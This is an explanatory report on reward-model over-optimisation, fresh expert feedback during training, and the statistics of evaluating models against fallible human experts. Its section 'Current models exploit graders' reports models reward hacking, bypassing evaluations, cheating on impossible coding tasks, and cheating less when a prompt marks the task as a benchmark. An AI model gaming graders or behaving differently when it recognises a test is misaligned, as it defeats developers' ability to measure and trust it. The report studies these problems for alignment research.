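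*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for over-optimisation in reinforcement learning also fits methods such as direct preference optimisation, so over-optimisation occurs even without a separate reward model.

Gao and colleagues also used their formula to predict the benefit of fresh feedback. If the developer retrains the proxy in each of k rounds, and each round covers an equal part of the distance d, the formula gives an extra gain of b × d × log k. With a = 1, b = 0.25 and d = 4, the total gain from reinforcement learning is 2.6 with a single proxy, 4.0 with four rounds and 5.4 with sixteen. The predicted gain has no upper limit as k increases, so the formula must fail at some number of rounds, as Gao and colleagues acknowledge. The prediction also assumes that a and b stay the same in every round.

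More recently, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how much movement a given number of comparisons can support. In their theoretical model, the best achievable gain is roughly proportional to

√(the smaller of K and log M)

where K is the KL divergence and M is the number of comparisons. Once K exceeds log M, moving further brings no benefit and risks over-optimisation. Log M is 5.3 for 200 comparisons and 9.9 for 20,000, so a hundred times as many labels supports less than twice the KL divergence.

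They tested the formula with a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the expert and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For their smallest proxy, √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gain, log M explained 99.0%, and growth in direct proportion to M explained only 57.1%. The results are good evidence that returns from additional labels diminish rapidly, but they hardly distinguish between √(log M) and log M.

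All the comparisons in this experiment came from the starting model, and the theory assumes that the developer chooses the pairs without knowing anything about their rewards. Fresh feedback is different because experts judge outputs that the policy has already moved towards. Aouad and colleagues leave that case to future work, along with tests on human preferences and on policies trained by reinforcement learning.

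### Current models exploit graders

Gao and colleagues used models from the GPT-3 series and warned that their curves might not hold for systems that can deliberately manipulate a proxy. Developers' reports indicate that much stronger models still pursue a grader's approval. Developers usually use the term *reward hacking* for earning a high score without doing the task.

OpenAI tested several checkpoints from a reinforcement-learning run of its o3 model that included no safety training. Researchers trained two copies of each checkpoint on invented documents. In one copy's documents, the grader preferred a certain feature of coding style and another authority preferred its opposite. The other copy's documents swapped these preferences. The difference between the copies' behaviour measures how far the model follows the grader. The model increasingly followed the grader's preference over the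 other authority's as reinforcement learning progressed.

In a statement about cybersecurity incidents involving its models, Anthropic wrote that reducing reward hacking in reinforcement learning becomes harder as models advance. But measured rates of hacking do not rise steadily. *Reward Hacking*, an unofficial summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that Mythos Preview hacked 37.5% of a set of impossible coding problems, compared with 45.0% for the older Claude Opus 4.6. A prompt discouraging hacks lowered the rates to 20.0% for Mythos Preview and 37.5% for Opus 4.6.

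Independent tests by the startup Gray Swan found that models differed widely in how often they bypassed evaluations. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluations less often* reports rates of 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra, 4.1% for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. The rates also depend on the test. On another benchmark, described in peralice's *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), Opus 5.5 cheated about 30% of the time and Fable 5.2 about 10%.

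Low cheating rates may partly reflect a model's ability to recognise tests. In one task that peralice studied, Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt included a sentence identifying the task as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same sentence barely affected the previous version, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. peralice describes these findings as very tentative because the work took only a couple of days.

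### Training with fresh expert feedback

Ye and Benton's method collects new expert labels as the policy changes. In the version that updates the proxy through its prompt, the loop has four steps:

1. Train the policy on the proxy reward for 50 steps.
2. Ask the expert to grade about 100 of the policy's new outputs. If the average expert score has not fallen by a standard deviation or more, return to step 1.
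3. Otherwise, stop and collect written feedback and scores from the expert on the current policy's outputs.
4. Use this feedback to update the proxy, then return to step 1.

The checks in step 2 matter because Ye and Benton found over-optimisation difficult to reverse.

In the first of two tasks, Qwen3-8B wrote short stories of about 1,000 words. Claude Opus 4.1 replaced the human expert, critiquing each story and then scoring it out of 100. In the second task, Claude Haiku 4.5 read a proposal for alignment research and planned the best first experiment. Claude Opus 4.5 was the expert. The proxy in each task was based on the same model as the policy, so it was much weaker than the expert.

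Training directly on the expert's scores raised them by 39 points for stories and 18 points for experiment plans, and these gains are defined as 100% of the performance gap. The proxy started with the same grading instructions as the expert. Training on it without ever updating it recovered 8% of the gap for stories and 39% for plans, or about 3 and 7 points. Even these gains required some expert grades, because the researchers used the expert to find the last checkpoint before performance fell.

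Ye and Benton updated the proxy in two ways. First, they changed only its prompt. A strong AI model compared ten expert gradings with the proxy's own and wrote a rubric, a list of criteria with instructions for scoring them. The researchers generated 10 or 20 candidate rubrics, measured how closely each one's scores matched the expert's on 800 to 960 outputs, and combined the best three. Second, they fine-tuned the proxy to reproduce the expert's whole critique and score.

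| Method | Stories (Qwen3-8B) | Experiment plans (Haiku 4.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy without updates | 8% | 39% |
| Proxy with prompt-based updates | Up to 35%, with 50 times fewer expert grades | Up to 35%, with 30 times fewer |
| Fine-tuned proxy, fewer grades | About 80%, with up to 20 times fewer | 100%, with 10 times fewer |
| Fine-tuned proxy, more grades | 100%, with 3 times fewer | 100% |

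The prompt-based updates look efficient for stories, but for experiment plans they did slightly worse than no updates. In both tasks, nearly all the benefit came before the second update. Later rubrics did not raise the expert's scores much, although Gao and colleagues' formula would lead a developer to expect more from repeated feedback. This version also used most of the expert grades to choose rubrics and check for decline, and only a few to write the rubrics.

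Putting complete examples of expert grading in the proxy's prompt mostly did not help, because the policy over-optimised against those prompts even faster. One version, which used separate examples for each story topic, did recover about 35% of the gap with around 5,000 expert grades. The same approach did not help with experiment plans.

Fine-tuning worked much better but needed more expert gradings at the start, because with only a few it reduced the story proxy's agreement with the expert. The smallest version therefore began with 3,000 gradings and added 1,500 at each update. By its first update it had used 4,500, which at an hour each would take one person more than two years. The method greatly reduces the amount of expert supervision needed, but it still requires far more gradings than a developer with an expert set of 200 could supply.

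To isolate the benefit of having the expert judge the trained policy's outputs, Ye and Benton used the story proxy from each successive round to train a new policy from scratch. The first proxy, which had learned only from the starting policy's stories, did not recover the full gap, but the proxies from the second and third rounds did. All of them agreed with the expert about equally well on the starting policy's stories, but the later ones agreed better on stories written after several hundred training steps.

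### Why written feedback lasted longer than scores

Ye and Benton also trained a story proxy to predict only the expert's numerical score. It had as many expert gradings as the largest version that learned from full critiques, but the policy over-optimised against it within 200 steps in every round. Each update restored the proxy's agreement with the expert, but that agreement quickly disappeared again.

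A score does not identify what made a story good or bad. If the best stories in a batch also happen to be the longest, a proxy can predict their scores well from length alone, and the policy can then raise its reward by writing more. A critique might instead be that the ending contradicts the opening. A proxy that learns to write such critiques has to look for contradictions, and making a story longer does not remove them. This explanation fits the results, although Ye and Benton did not test which features each proxy used.

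The proxy trained on critiques also wrote out its reasoning before giving a score, while the other gave a score directly. Some of the extra robustness may therefore come from reasoning during grading.

Another comparison gives more direct evidence about the critiques. The researchers had the proxy grade a story with the expert's feedback in view, then trained it to produce the same grading without the feedback. They discarded any grading that mentioned the feedback. This recovered about 80% of the gap whether or not the feedback included the expert's score. Human experts might therefore be able to write comments without giving a score, which many people find hard to do consistently.

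### Choosing which outputs to send

Ye and Benton compared choosing outputs for feedback at random with choosing those on which the proxy's repeated grades varied most, or those on which the proxy and the expert disagreed most. Neither alternative improved the proxy's agreement with the expert over random selection, either at the start or after training. Agreement differed more between two prompts written from the same outputs than between the averages for the selection rules.

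The researchers chose only five or ten examples for a prompt from a pool of about 100, so their comparison is weak evidence about choosing thousands of outputs for fine-tuning. But research on reward models trained on preferences has found a similar result. According to *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026), Gleave and Irving found in 2022 that selecting cases by the uncertainty of a group of reward models did no better than random sampling.

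*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, reports a more encouraging result. Its algorithm updates both the reward model and the policy as each batch of preferences arrives, and tries to select informative comparisons. It used fewer than 20,000 labels to match ordinary training on 200,000 labels collected in advance. The algorithm also models the reward model's uncertainty and adds a small positive amount to every reward, so the tenfold reduction in labels does not show how much the choice of comparisons contributed. By extrapolation, the researchers expect a thousandfold reduction with a million labels.

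### Predicting whether the proxy will help

A developer would like to know whether a proxy is good enough before training on it. Ye and Benton derive a simple test. The average expert reward is the sum, over all possible outputs, of each output's probability times its expert reward. A training step therefore changes it by

change = sum of (change in probability × expert reward)

Reinforcement learning raises the probability of outputs with a positive proxy advantage. As an approximation, suppose each output's probability changes by

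change in probability = η × probability × proxy advantage

where η is the size of the step. Substituting this into the first equation gives

change = η × average of (proxy advantage × expert reward)

The proxy advantages average zero, so subtracting the average expert reward from every expert reward makes no difference:

change = η × average of (proxy advantage × expert advantage)

The expert reward should rise if this average product is positive.

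Suppose a policy can produce four outputs, each with a probability of 25%. Here, an output's advantage is its score minus the average score, not divided by the standard deviation.

| Output | Expert score | Proxy score | Expert advantage | Proxy advantage | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 70 | +25 | +10 | 250 |
| B | 60 | 90 | +5 | +30 | 150 |
| C | 50 | 50 | −5 | −10 | 50 |
| D | 30 | 30 | −25 | −30 | 750 |

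The products average 300. With η = 0.01, the predicted increase in the average expert score is 3 points, and the new probabilities do raise it from 55 to 58. The correlation between the two sets of advantages is 0.74, which a developer might consider good. The next table shows what happens if training continues with many small steps of the same kind.

| | Start | After one step | At the peak | In the end |
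|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of A | 25% | 27.5% | 21.2% | 0% |
| Probability of B | 25% | 32.5% | 70.5% | 100% |
| Probability of C | 25% | 22.5% | 6.4% | 0% |
| Probability of D | 25% | 17.5% | 1.9% | 0% |
| Average expert score | 55 | 58 | 63 | 60 |
| Average proxy score | 60 | 65 | 82 | 90 |

At first, most of the improvement comes from writing D less often, because the proxy and the expert both rank D worst. Once C and D are rare, most of the remaining choice is between A and B, which the proxy ranks the wrong way round. The average product, recalculated with the policy's new probabilities, therefore reaches zero at the peak and then becomes negative, even though the proxy has not changed and the policy has written nothing new.

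The developer therefore has to repeat the test on fresh outputs. Ye and Benton likewise found that agreement fell during training, and fell faster for proxies that were easier to exploit. Among proxies built the same way, those with a higher initial correlation usually led to better policies.

Even a positive correlation on fresh outputs did not guarantee that the expert's scores would improve. Ye and Benton compared the test's predictions with actual training runs and found that it almost always predicted a rise, even while the scores were falling. In one case it correctly predicted a fall but greatly underestimated its size.

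The approximation treats each output's probability as changing independently of the others. But in a neural network, a reward for one long story can make all stories longer, including those that are already too long. Ye and Benton also observed that performance could collapse suddenly, with outputs that were incoherent, contained invented facts or were too long. Outputs sampled just before such a collapse may show few signs of it.

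Averaging correlations can also be misleading. Ye and Benton calculated the correlation for each request and took the average, which gives every request equal weight. Suppose the correlation is 0.9 for one request, where the expert's scores have a standard deviation of 1 point, and −0.5 for another, where they have a standard deviation of 10. The average correlation is 0.2. But if the proxy's advantages have a standard deviation of 1 for both requests, as in Group Relative Policy Optimization, the average products are 0.9 and −5, so the expected effect of training is negative. To predict the change in the expert's score, a developer should average the products instead.

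The test also requires many expert grades. Ye and Benton needed on the order of 1,000 graded outputs to measure the correlation clearly. With 200 independent outputs, the standard error of the correlation could be about 0.07. That might be precise enough to tell a strong correlation from none, but not to choose between grading prompts whose correlations differ by about 0.1, as Ye and Benton's did.

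### Limits of the experiments

Ye and Benton ran each method only once or twice. They say the differences between methods were large compared with those between repeated runs, but runs with identical data still varied considerably. They also tested only two tasks and two policies, so it is unclear why fine-tuning with the smaller numbers of grades recovered the whole gap for experiment plans but not for stories. The story runs became unstable in later rounds, which better training settings might have prevented.

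The simulated expert makes the results harder to apply to human experts. Claude Opus 4.1's score for the same story varied with a standard deviation of 4 to 5 points, but every score came from one model with one set of instructions, whereas several human experts would also disagree about what makes a story good. In the other task, the policy, proxy and expert were all Claude models, and their similar training may have made the expert's judgement easier for the proxy to learn.

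The 100% mark is approximate. Ye and Benton chose by hand when to stop training directly on the expert's scores, because the outputs eventually became too alike. A different stopping point would have changed all the percentages.

### Limiting how far the policy moves

Developers can also delay over-optimisation without collecting more labels. The most common method subtracts a penalty for moving away from the starting model. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, gives the objective as

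average proxy reward − β × KL divergence from the starting model

In the example with four outputs, a penalty with β = 16.7 would make training settle at the peak, where the average expert score is 63. With a much smaller β, the policy would go past the peak, and with a much larger one, it would hardly improve. The developer still needs expert labels to choose β, just as they do to decide when to stop training.

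In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the penalty also had the same effect as stopping early, because the simulated expert's score at a given KL divergence was the same with or without it. They cautioned that this result could depend on their training settings. *PIRA* (2025) mentions the opposite risk, that methods which keep the policy close to known behaviour often leave some of its potential unused.

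A different measure of distance may give better protection. According to *Goodhart in the Planner* (2026), Huang and colleagues showed that a penalty based on the *chi-squared divergence* has guarantees that a KL penalty cannot have. The KL divergence averages the logarithm of the ratio of an output's probability under the policy to its probability under the starting model. The chi-squared divergence averages the ratio itself and subtracts 1. Suppose training raises the probability of an output from 0.1% to 50%, a ratio of 500. This output adds about 3 to the KL divergence (0.5 × log 500) but 250 to the chi-squared divergence (0.5 × 500). The chi-squared penalty is therefore much stronger against outputs that were once rare, which experts are also least likely to have judged.

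### Combining several reward models

Another remedy is to train several reward models and combine their scores cautiously, for example by taking the lowest. In the example, suppose a second reward model gives A 75 and B 65. The lowest scores are then 70 for A and 65 for B, which correctly puts A above B. But if the second model also gives B 88, the lowest score for B is still 88, and the policy learns to write B as before.

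As with panels of AI judges, the benefit of combining reward models depends on whether they make different mistakes. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* cites experiments in which cautious combinations substantially reduced over-optimisation, particularly when the training labels were noisy. This is plausible, since random label errors can affect each model differently, whereas a consistent bias would probably affect them all. *UMM-RM* (2025) adds that using several models often increases the resources needed for training or for scoring outputs.

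Penalties and combined reward models can let a developer train for more steps before experts start to rate the outputs lower, but experts still have to judge new outputs to detect when that decline has begun. A developer with 200 expert labels has enough for only two of Ye and Benton's checks, so it would make sense to use a fairly strong penalty, train for a short time and keep at least half of the labels for outputs written after training has started.

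## Checking the result when experts also err

The expert labels that a developer saves for the end can show whether the finished model is good enough to use only if they have not influenced it, either through training or through the choice between candidates. Suppose a developer has 20 reward models that each agree with experts on exactly 80% of all cases, and compares them on the same 50 expert labels. If the models' errors are independent, the highest-scoring model will score about 90% on average, even though it is no better than the others.

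With 500 labels, the winner's score would still be about 3 points too high. The developer can avoid the problem by choosing the winner on one set of labels and measuring it once on another. If the developer dislikes the result, changes the model and measures it again on the same labels, those labels have become part of the selection too.

Checking results while labels are still arriving causes a similar problem. An ordinary 95% interval assumes that the sample size was fixed in advance, but a developer who checks after every ten labels and stops at the first good result has many chances to get one by luck. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) develops intervals for AI judgements corrected by targeted human audits, and these intervals stay valid no matter when the developer stops.

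### Rare failures

If a model fails on 0.5% of cases, a random sample of 200 contains one failure on average. The probability that it contains none is 0.995^200, or 37%, so the developer would often find no failures.

A clean record does rule out high failure rates. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) gives the exact calculation. The 95% upper limit, U, is the failure rate at which n cases without a failure would have only a 5% chance:

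(1 − U)^n = 0.05, so U = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

| Random cases, none of them a failure | Upper limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 200 | 1.5% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

Each limit has a 5% chance of being too low, so a developer who checks for ten kinds of failure needs stricter limits. To be 95% confident in all ten limits at once, the developer can calculate each at 99.5% confidence. Ruling out a 1% failure rate for every kind then takes about 530 clean cases instead of 300.

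Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how far a clean record should change someone's mind. With 520 test prompts, a clean record is 14 times less likely if the model fails on 1% of prompts than if it fails on 0.5%, but only 1.3 times less likely at a failure rate of 0.1% than at 0.05%. The same result is therefore strong evidence about a common failure but almost no evidence about a rare one. Kaur compared eight evaluation suites with this standard and found them adequate for common harms but several orders of magnitude too small for rare, catastrophic ones.

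Searching for failures can be far more efficient than running a fixed set of prompts. Suppose a team of testers can make 90% of unsafe models fail but only 10% of safe ones. The team is then nine times as likely to fail to break a safe model as an unsafe one. At the lower pair of failure rates, a fixed set of prompts would need about 4,400 clean results to provide the same evidence. But if the testers can also break 90% of safe models, their failure to break a model gives no evidence about whether it is safe. Kaur chose these rates for illustration, and a developer would have to estimate them from models already known to be safe or unsafe.

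Some kinds of failure may not have appeared yet. A classical method estimates the chance that the next case will show a new kind by dividing the number of kinds seen exactly once by the number of cases. If experts found six kinds of failure once each in 200 cases, the estimate is 3%. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) derives an upper limit on this chance that remains valid throughout testing.

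All these calculations assume that the test cases resemble those the model will handle in use. The upper limit does not apply to users' questions about subjects missing from the test.

### Bad subgroups behind a good average

Suppose that 5% of medical questions concern doses for children. The model answers half of these well and 95% of the others, so its average is about 93%. A random sample of 200 contains about ten questions on children's doses. If experts reject five of the ten answers, the 95% interval for the model's accuracy on this group runs from 19% to 81%. To measure accuracy on this group properly, the developer has to sample more of these questions, then count them as 5% of the total when calculating the overall average.

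Subtracting the grader's average bias can also hide large errors on one group of questions. Suppose a grader overstates the share of good answers by 38 points for children's doses and understates it by 2 points elsewhere. If 5% of the questions are about children's doses, its average bias is zero. The overall estimate is correct, but the model still looks much better at children's doses than it is. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) warns that such uneven judges can make an evaluation biased or unstable, and offers a version of its method that allows for different error rates in different groups, which requires expert labels for each group.

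### Agreement with a fallible expert

The calculations so far treat the expert's verdict as the truth. Suppose instead that an expert and a proxy are each right on 90% of yes-or-no cases and err independently. They agree if both are right or both are wrong:

0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82

Even a perfect proxy would agree with this expert on only 90% of cases. A developer who knows the expert's accuracy can correct for it:

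proxy's accuracy = (agreement − 0.10) / 0.80

An agreement of 82% gives 0.72 / 0.80 = 90%, which is right. The formula fails if the two share errors.

| Cases on which both are wrong | Agreement | Proxy's accuracy by the formula | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (independent errors) | 82% | 90% | 90% |
| 5% | 90% | 100% | 90% |
| 10% (identical errors) | 100% | 112.5% | 90% |

If half of the proxy's mistakes are also the expert's, the proxy looks perfect.

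Expert errors also affect estimates of quality. If 90% of answers are good and experts misjudge a tenth of the good ones and a tenth of the bad ones, they approve 82%. Using their labels to correct the grader's bias then gives an estimate of 82% on average, however many labels they provide. Two models would still rank in the right order on average if experts misjudged both models' answers at these rates, but the estimated difference between them would be a fifth too small.

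When failures are rare, even a small rate of expert error is enough to make the count unreliable. Suppose 0.5% of answers are dangerous and experts wrongly flag 1% of safe ones. Among 1,000 answers, they would flag about ten safe answers and at most about five dangerous ones. If they also miss 30% of dangerous answers, 300 cases without a flag support an upper limit of 1.4% on the rate of dangerous answers, instead of the 1.0% that would apply if they missed none.

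Correcting for expert error can raise a grader's estimated accuracy considerably. In GDPval, professionals agreed with each other on 71% of comparisons and with an automated grader on 66%. If every comparison had one right answer and all errors were independent, each professional would be right on about 82% of comparisons and the grader on about 75%. Neither condition is likely to hold exactly.

Agreement also depends on how often each judge says yes. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) asked two people whether AI agents had complied with a written policy. Their raw agreement rose from 65.0% to 74.2% during the process, but both had also begun to answer "compliant" more often. Cohen's kappa allows for this:

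kappa = (agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

It stayed at 0.306, which implies that chance agreement had risen from about 50% to 63%. A developer who looked only at raw agreement would have wrongly concluded that there was an improvement.

### Mistakes and real disagreements

Having several experts label the same case reduces the effect of independent mistakes. If three experts are each right on 90% of cases and err independently, their majority is right on 97%, and the majority of five such experts is right on 99%. As with panels of AI judges, the gain is smaller if the experts share errors.

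Real differences in values do not shrink in this way. Suppose 60% of physicians prefer a frank answer about a poor prognosis, 40% prefer a gentler one, and all of them would choose the same way again. More labels give a more precise estimate of the 60%, but they don't produce a right answer. A majority vote can hide the split. With three physicians per case, the frank answer wins 65% of the time, and with 101 it wins 98%. A reward model trained on the majority labels from the larger panels would predict that almost everyone prefers frankness. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) cites earlier research in which majority voting under-represented some social groups.

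A developer can begin to separate the two by showing the same people the same cases again. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how people want language models to use memory, did this with ten participants after three days. They preferred the same response in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. This is the rate we would expect if each person had a fixed preference and reported it correctly 80% of the time, with independent errors. Participants repeated 73.9% of the choices they had first marked "much better" and 58.6% of those they had marked "slightly better", although with so few comparisons the difference could be due to chance. The researchers used only the stronger preferences to test their models.

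In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues argue that some annotators have no preference to report, and others form one on the spot from whatever seems relevant. When they removed highly inconsistent annotators from public preference data, the majority verdict on whether content was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts. This shows that the choice of annotators matters, but not that the new verdicts are better, because removing annotators can flip any close vote.

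A consistency test doesn't detect when annotators interpret the same word differently. An annotator who always reads "helpful" as "informative" will pass it, as will one who always reads it as "emotionally supportive". Ghafouri and colleagues point out that disagreement of this kind calls for clearer instructions, whereas a real difference in values may call for models that adapt to different users.

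*How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?*, an earlier study by Yeh, Tao and colleagues (2024), gives some idea of how common each cause is. It compared the human labels in Anthropic-HH, a widely used set of preference pairs, with the choices of eight reward models. For about 26% of pairs, at most three models agreed with the human label. The share was 39% for pairs about harmlessness and 21% for those about helpfulness.

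Reward models can be wrong too, so three annotators judged 160 of the pairs again and explained their choices. They could also answer that both responses were good or both bad, and they often called both responses bad in the harmlessness pairs. The researchers then looked for causes in three groups of doubtful labels:

| Cause | All eight reward models and most annotators rejected the label | The new annotators disagreed with one another | Most annotators called both responses bad |
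|---|---|---|---|
| Clear labelling mistake | 64% | 2% | 0% |
| Highly subjective question | 6% | 28% | 0% |
| Different criteria | 6% | 29% | 25% |
| Different thresholds for the same criterion | 6% | 37% | 0% |
| Both responses harmful, false or irrelevant | 18% | 4% | 75% |

Repeated labelling would correct many of the labels in the first group but few in the other two. The percentages are rough because they come from small samples and the researchers' own coding.

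In later measurements, too, human agreement depended heavily on the task. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) repeated 14 annotation studies and measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which, like kappa, corrects for chance. In the seven studies with more reliable human labels, people's agreement with one another averaged 0.61, and recent AI models' agreement with people ranged from 0.47 to 0.64. In the other seven, people averaged 0.28 and the models ranged from 0.29 to 0.44. An AI judge may therefore have low agreement with experts because the experts disagree with one another. Even a judge that agrees with people as much as they agree with one another could share their errors.

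In *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026), people agreed on 94.4% of comparisons for ordinary prompts but only 40.0% for prompts tailored to one user. The second figure has a margin of error of 43 points, so it is only weak evidence of lower agreement. For the tailored prompts, annotators had to judge on behalf of a user whose preferences they might not share. In such cases, the user's own judgement may be more useful than an outside expert's.

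### Metrics that save human annotation

Developers often need to know which of two systems people would prefer, and by how much. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) applies prediction-powered inference to this question, using human scores from machine-translation competitions. Both systems translate the same sentences, people score some of the translations, and an automatic metric scores all of them. The method estimates the average difference in human scores, using the metric's differences as the control variate.

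When a metric scores many sentences, it reduces the human annotation needed by a fraction of about ρ², where ρ is the correlation between the human and metric score differences for a pair of systems. Gao, Sicilia and Shi average this fraction over all pairs of systems. The table shows five of the 31 metrics they tested on English–German translations by 14 systems.

| Metric | Correlation with people on systems' average scores | Human annotation saved |
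|---|---|---|
| MetricX-XXL | 0.95 | 15.5% |
| COMET-22 | 0.92 | 14.0% |
| COMET-20 | 0.96 | 9.1% |
| chrF | 0.85 | 2.7% |
| BLEU | 0.69 | 1.3% |

A metric can rank systems well if its errors average out over many sentences, but it reduces variance only if it predicts people's scores sentence by sentence. COMET-20 ranked the systems slightly better than MetricX-XXL but saved many fewer human labels. Even with the best metric, 100 human labels gave only as much precision as 118 labels used alone, well short of the factor of two discussed earlier.

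Using the same sentences for both systems, a paired design, removes much of the variation in difficulty. This makes the metric less useful, because it partly predicts how hard a sentence is. The paired design was still better in at least 92% of comparisons on each of six datasets.

Without human labels, nominal 95% intervals based only on GEMBA, an AI judge, contained the true difference about 30% of the time, while the corrected intervals contained it close to 95% of the time.

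The correction can fail with very few labels. In simulations with 20 human labels and two equally good systems, a test designed to declare a false winner 5% of the time did so in up to 12.3% of runs. The test estimates λ and the variance from the same few labels, which can cause it to understate the uncertainty. A permutation test stayed close to 5%. It repeatedly reverses the signs of randomly chosen score differences and counts how often the result is at least as large as the observed one. The permutation test requires the differences to be symmetrically distributed around their average.

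Gao, Sicilia and Shi tested only translation and did not model disagreement between annotators. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) extends the approach to search results, where people label individual documents but the score is for a whole query.

### Rankings from adaptively collected feedback

Platforms such as Arena choose which models to compare partly from earlier votes, for example by showing leading models more often. This uses people's time well, but it can distort the ranking because the usual preference formula gives each model a single score. If models are good at different things, that score is only an approximation, and it depends on which pairs people compared most.

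*Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (Sargent, Sun and colleagues, 2026) corrects for this with *PP-Rank*. The method weights each human vote by the inverse of its pair's chance of selection. It then uses the weighted votes to estimate and subtract the bias in an AI judge's predictions on prompts without human votes.

They tested it on responses by ten models to about 64,000 prompts. Each of 1,000 simulated evaluations used 30,000 prompts judged only by AI and 10,000 comparisons that had simulated human votes. Each figure in the table is for the pair of models whose 90% intervals contained the true score difference least often.

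| Rule for choosing pairs | Votes only, unweighted | Votes only, weighted | PPI++ | PP-Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favour the top five models | 40% | 88% | 0% | 88% |
| Favour close contests | 50% | 87% | 0% | 88% |
| Arena's 2024 rule | 88% | 88% | 86% | 87% |
| Variant of Arena's 2025 rule | 72% | 88% | 17% | 88% |

PPI++ assumes random sampling, so under most of these rules it gave intervals centred on the wrong value. PP-Rank's mean squared error was 30% to 36% lower than that of weighted votes alone, which is equivalent to having about 1.4 to 1.6 times as many votes. Random comparisons with votes alone identified the best model in 38% of simulations. Targeting the comparisons raised this to 52%, and adding PP-Rank raised it to 74%.

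The savings may be smaller with real voters. The simulated votes came from a reward model whose preferences may resemble those of the AI judges. The researchers also tuned the judge's predictions on votes from the same reward model, though on separate prompts.

PP-Rank requires the platform to know the probability of choosing each pair and to keep it above a fixed minimum. Prompts and preferences must come from a stable population, and the rule for choosing pairs must stabilize over time. In a separate simulation, a perfect judge let the platform cut its evaluation costs by 53% at about the same precision, by comparing expensive models less often. A judge halfway between perfect and uninformative cut them by 14%. Sargent and colleagues also prove that if people's choices are noisy, a platform cannot stop sampling a pair and still estimate its win rate at the usual speed, even with a good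 judge.

### Outputs that no expert can judge

For some outputs, no available expert may be able to tell good from bad. Suppose experts approve 80% of any model's security designs, whether or not the designs are sound. Subtracting the grader's bias then gives an estimate of 80% for every model. More labels narrow the interval around 80%, and held-out labels from the same experts also give about 80%. If the grader favors the same features as the experts, they will also often agree. Fresh feedback during training would then teach the policy to produce those features.

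*Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback* proposes to model what annotators know by adjusting the usual preference formula for how well each annotator's choice is likely to match their true preferences. In its test, the resulting preference models gave more weight to qualities such as factual accuracy. The adjustment can help when annotators judge some cases well and the developer can tell which ones. If they are guessing on every case, a correct adjustment gives their choices no weight, so the model can't learn anything from them.

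When experts also err, the developer needs evidence that does not depend on their opinion of the output, such as whether a design later withstands an attack or whether reviewers find flaws deliberately planted in it. Planted flaws are useful only if they are about as hard to find as the model's own, and experts cannot confirm this if they are unable to find the model's flaws.
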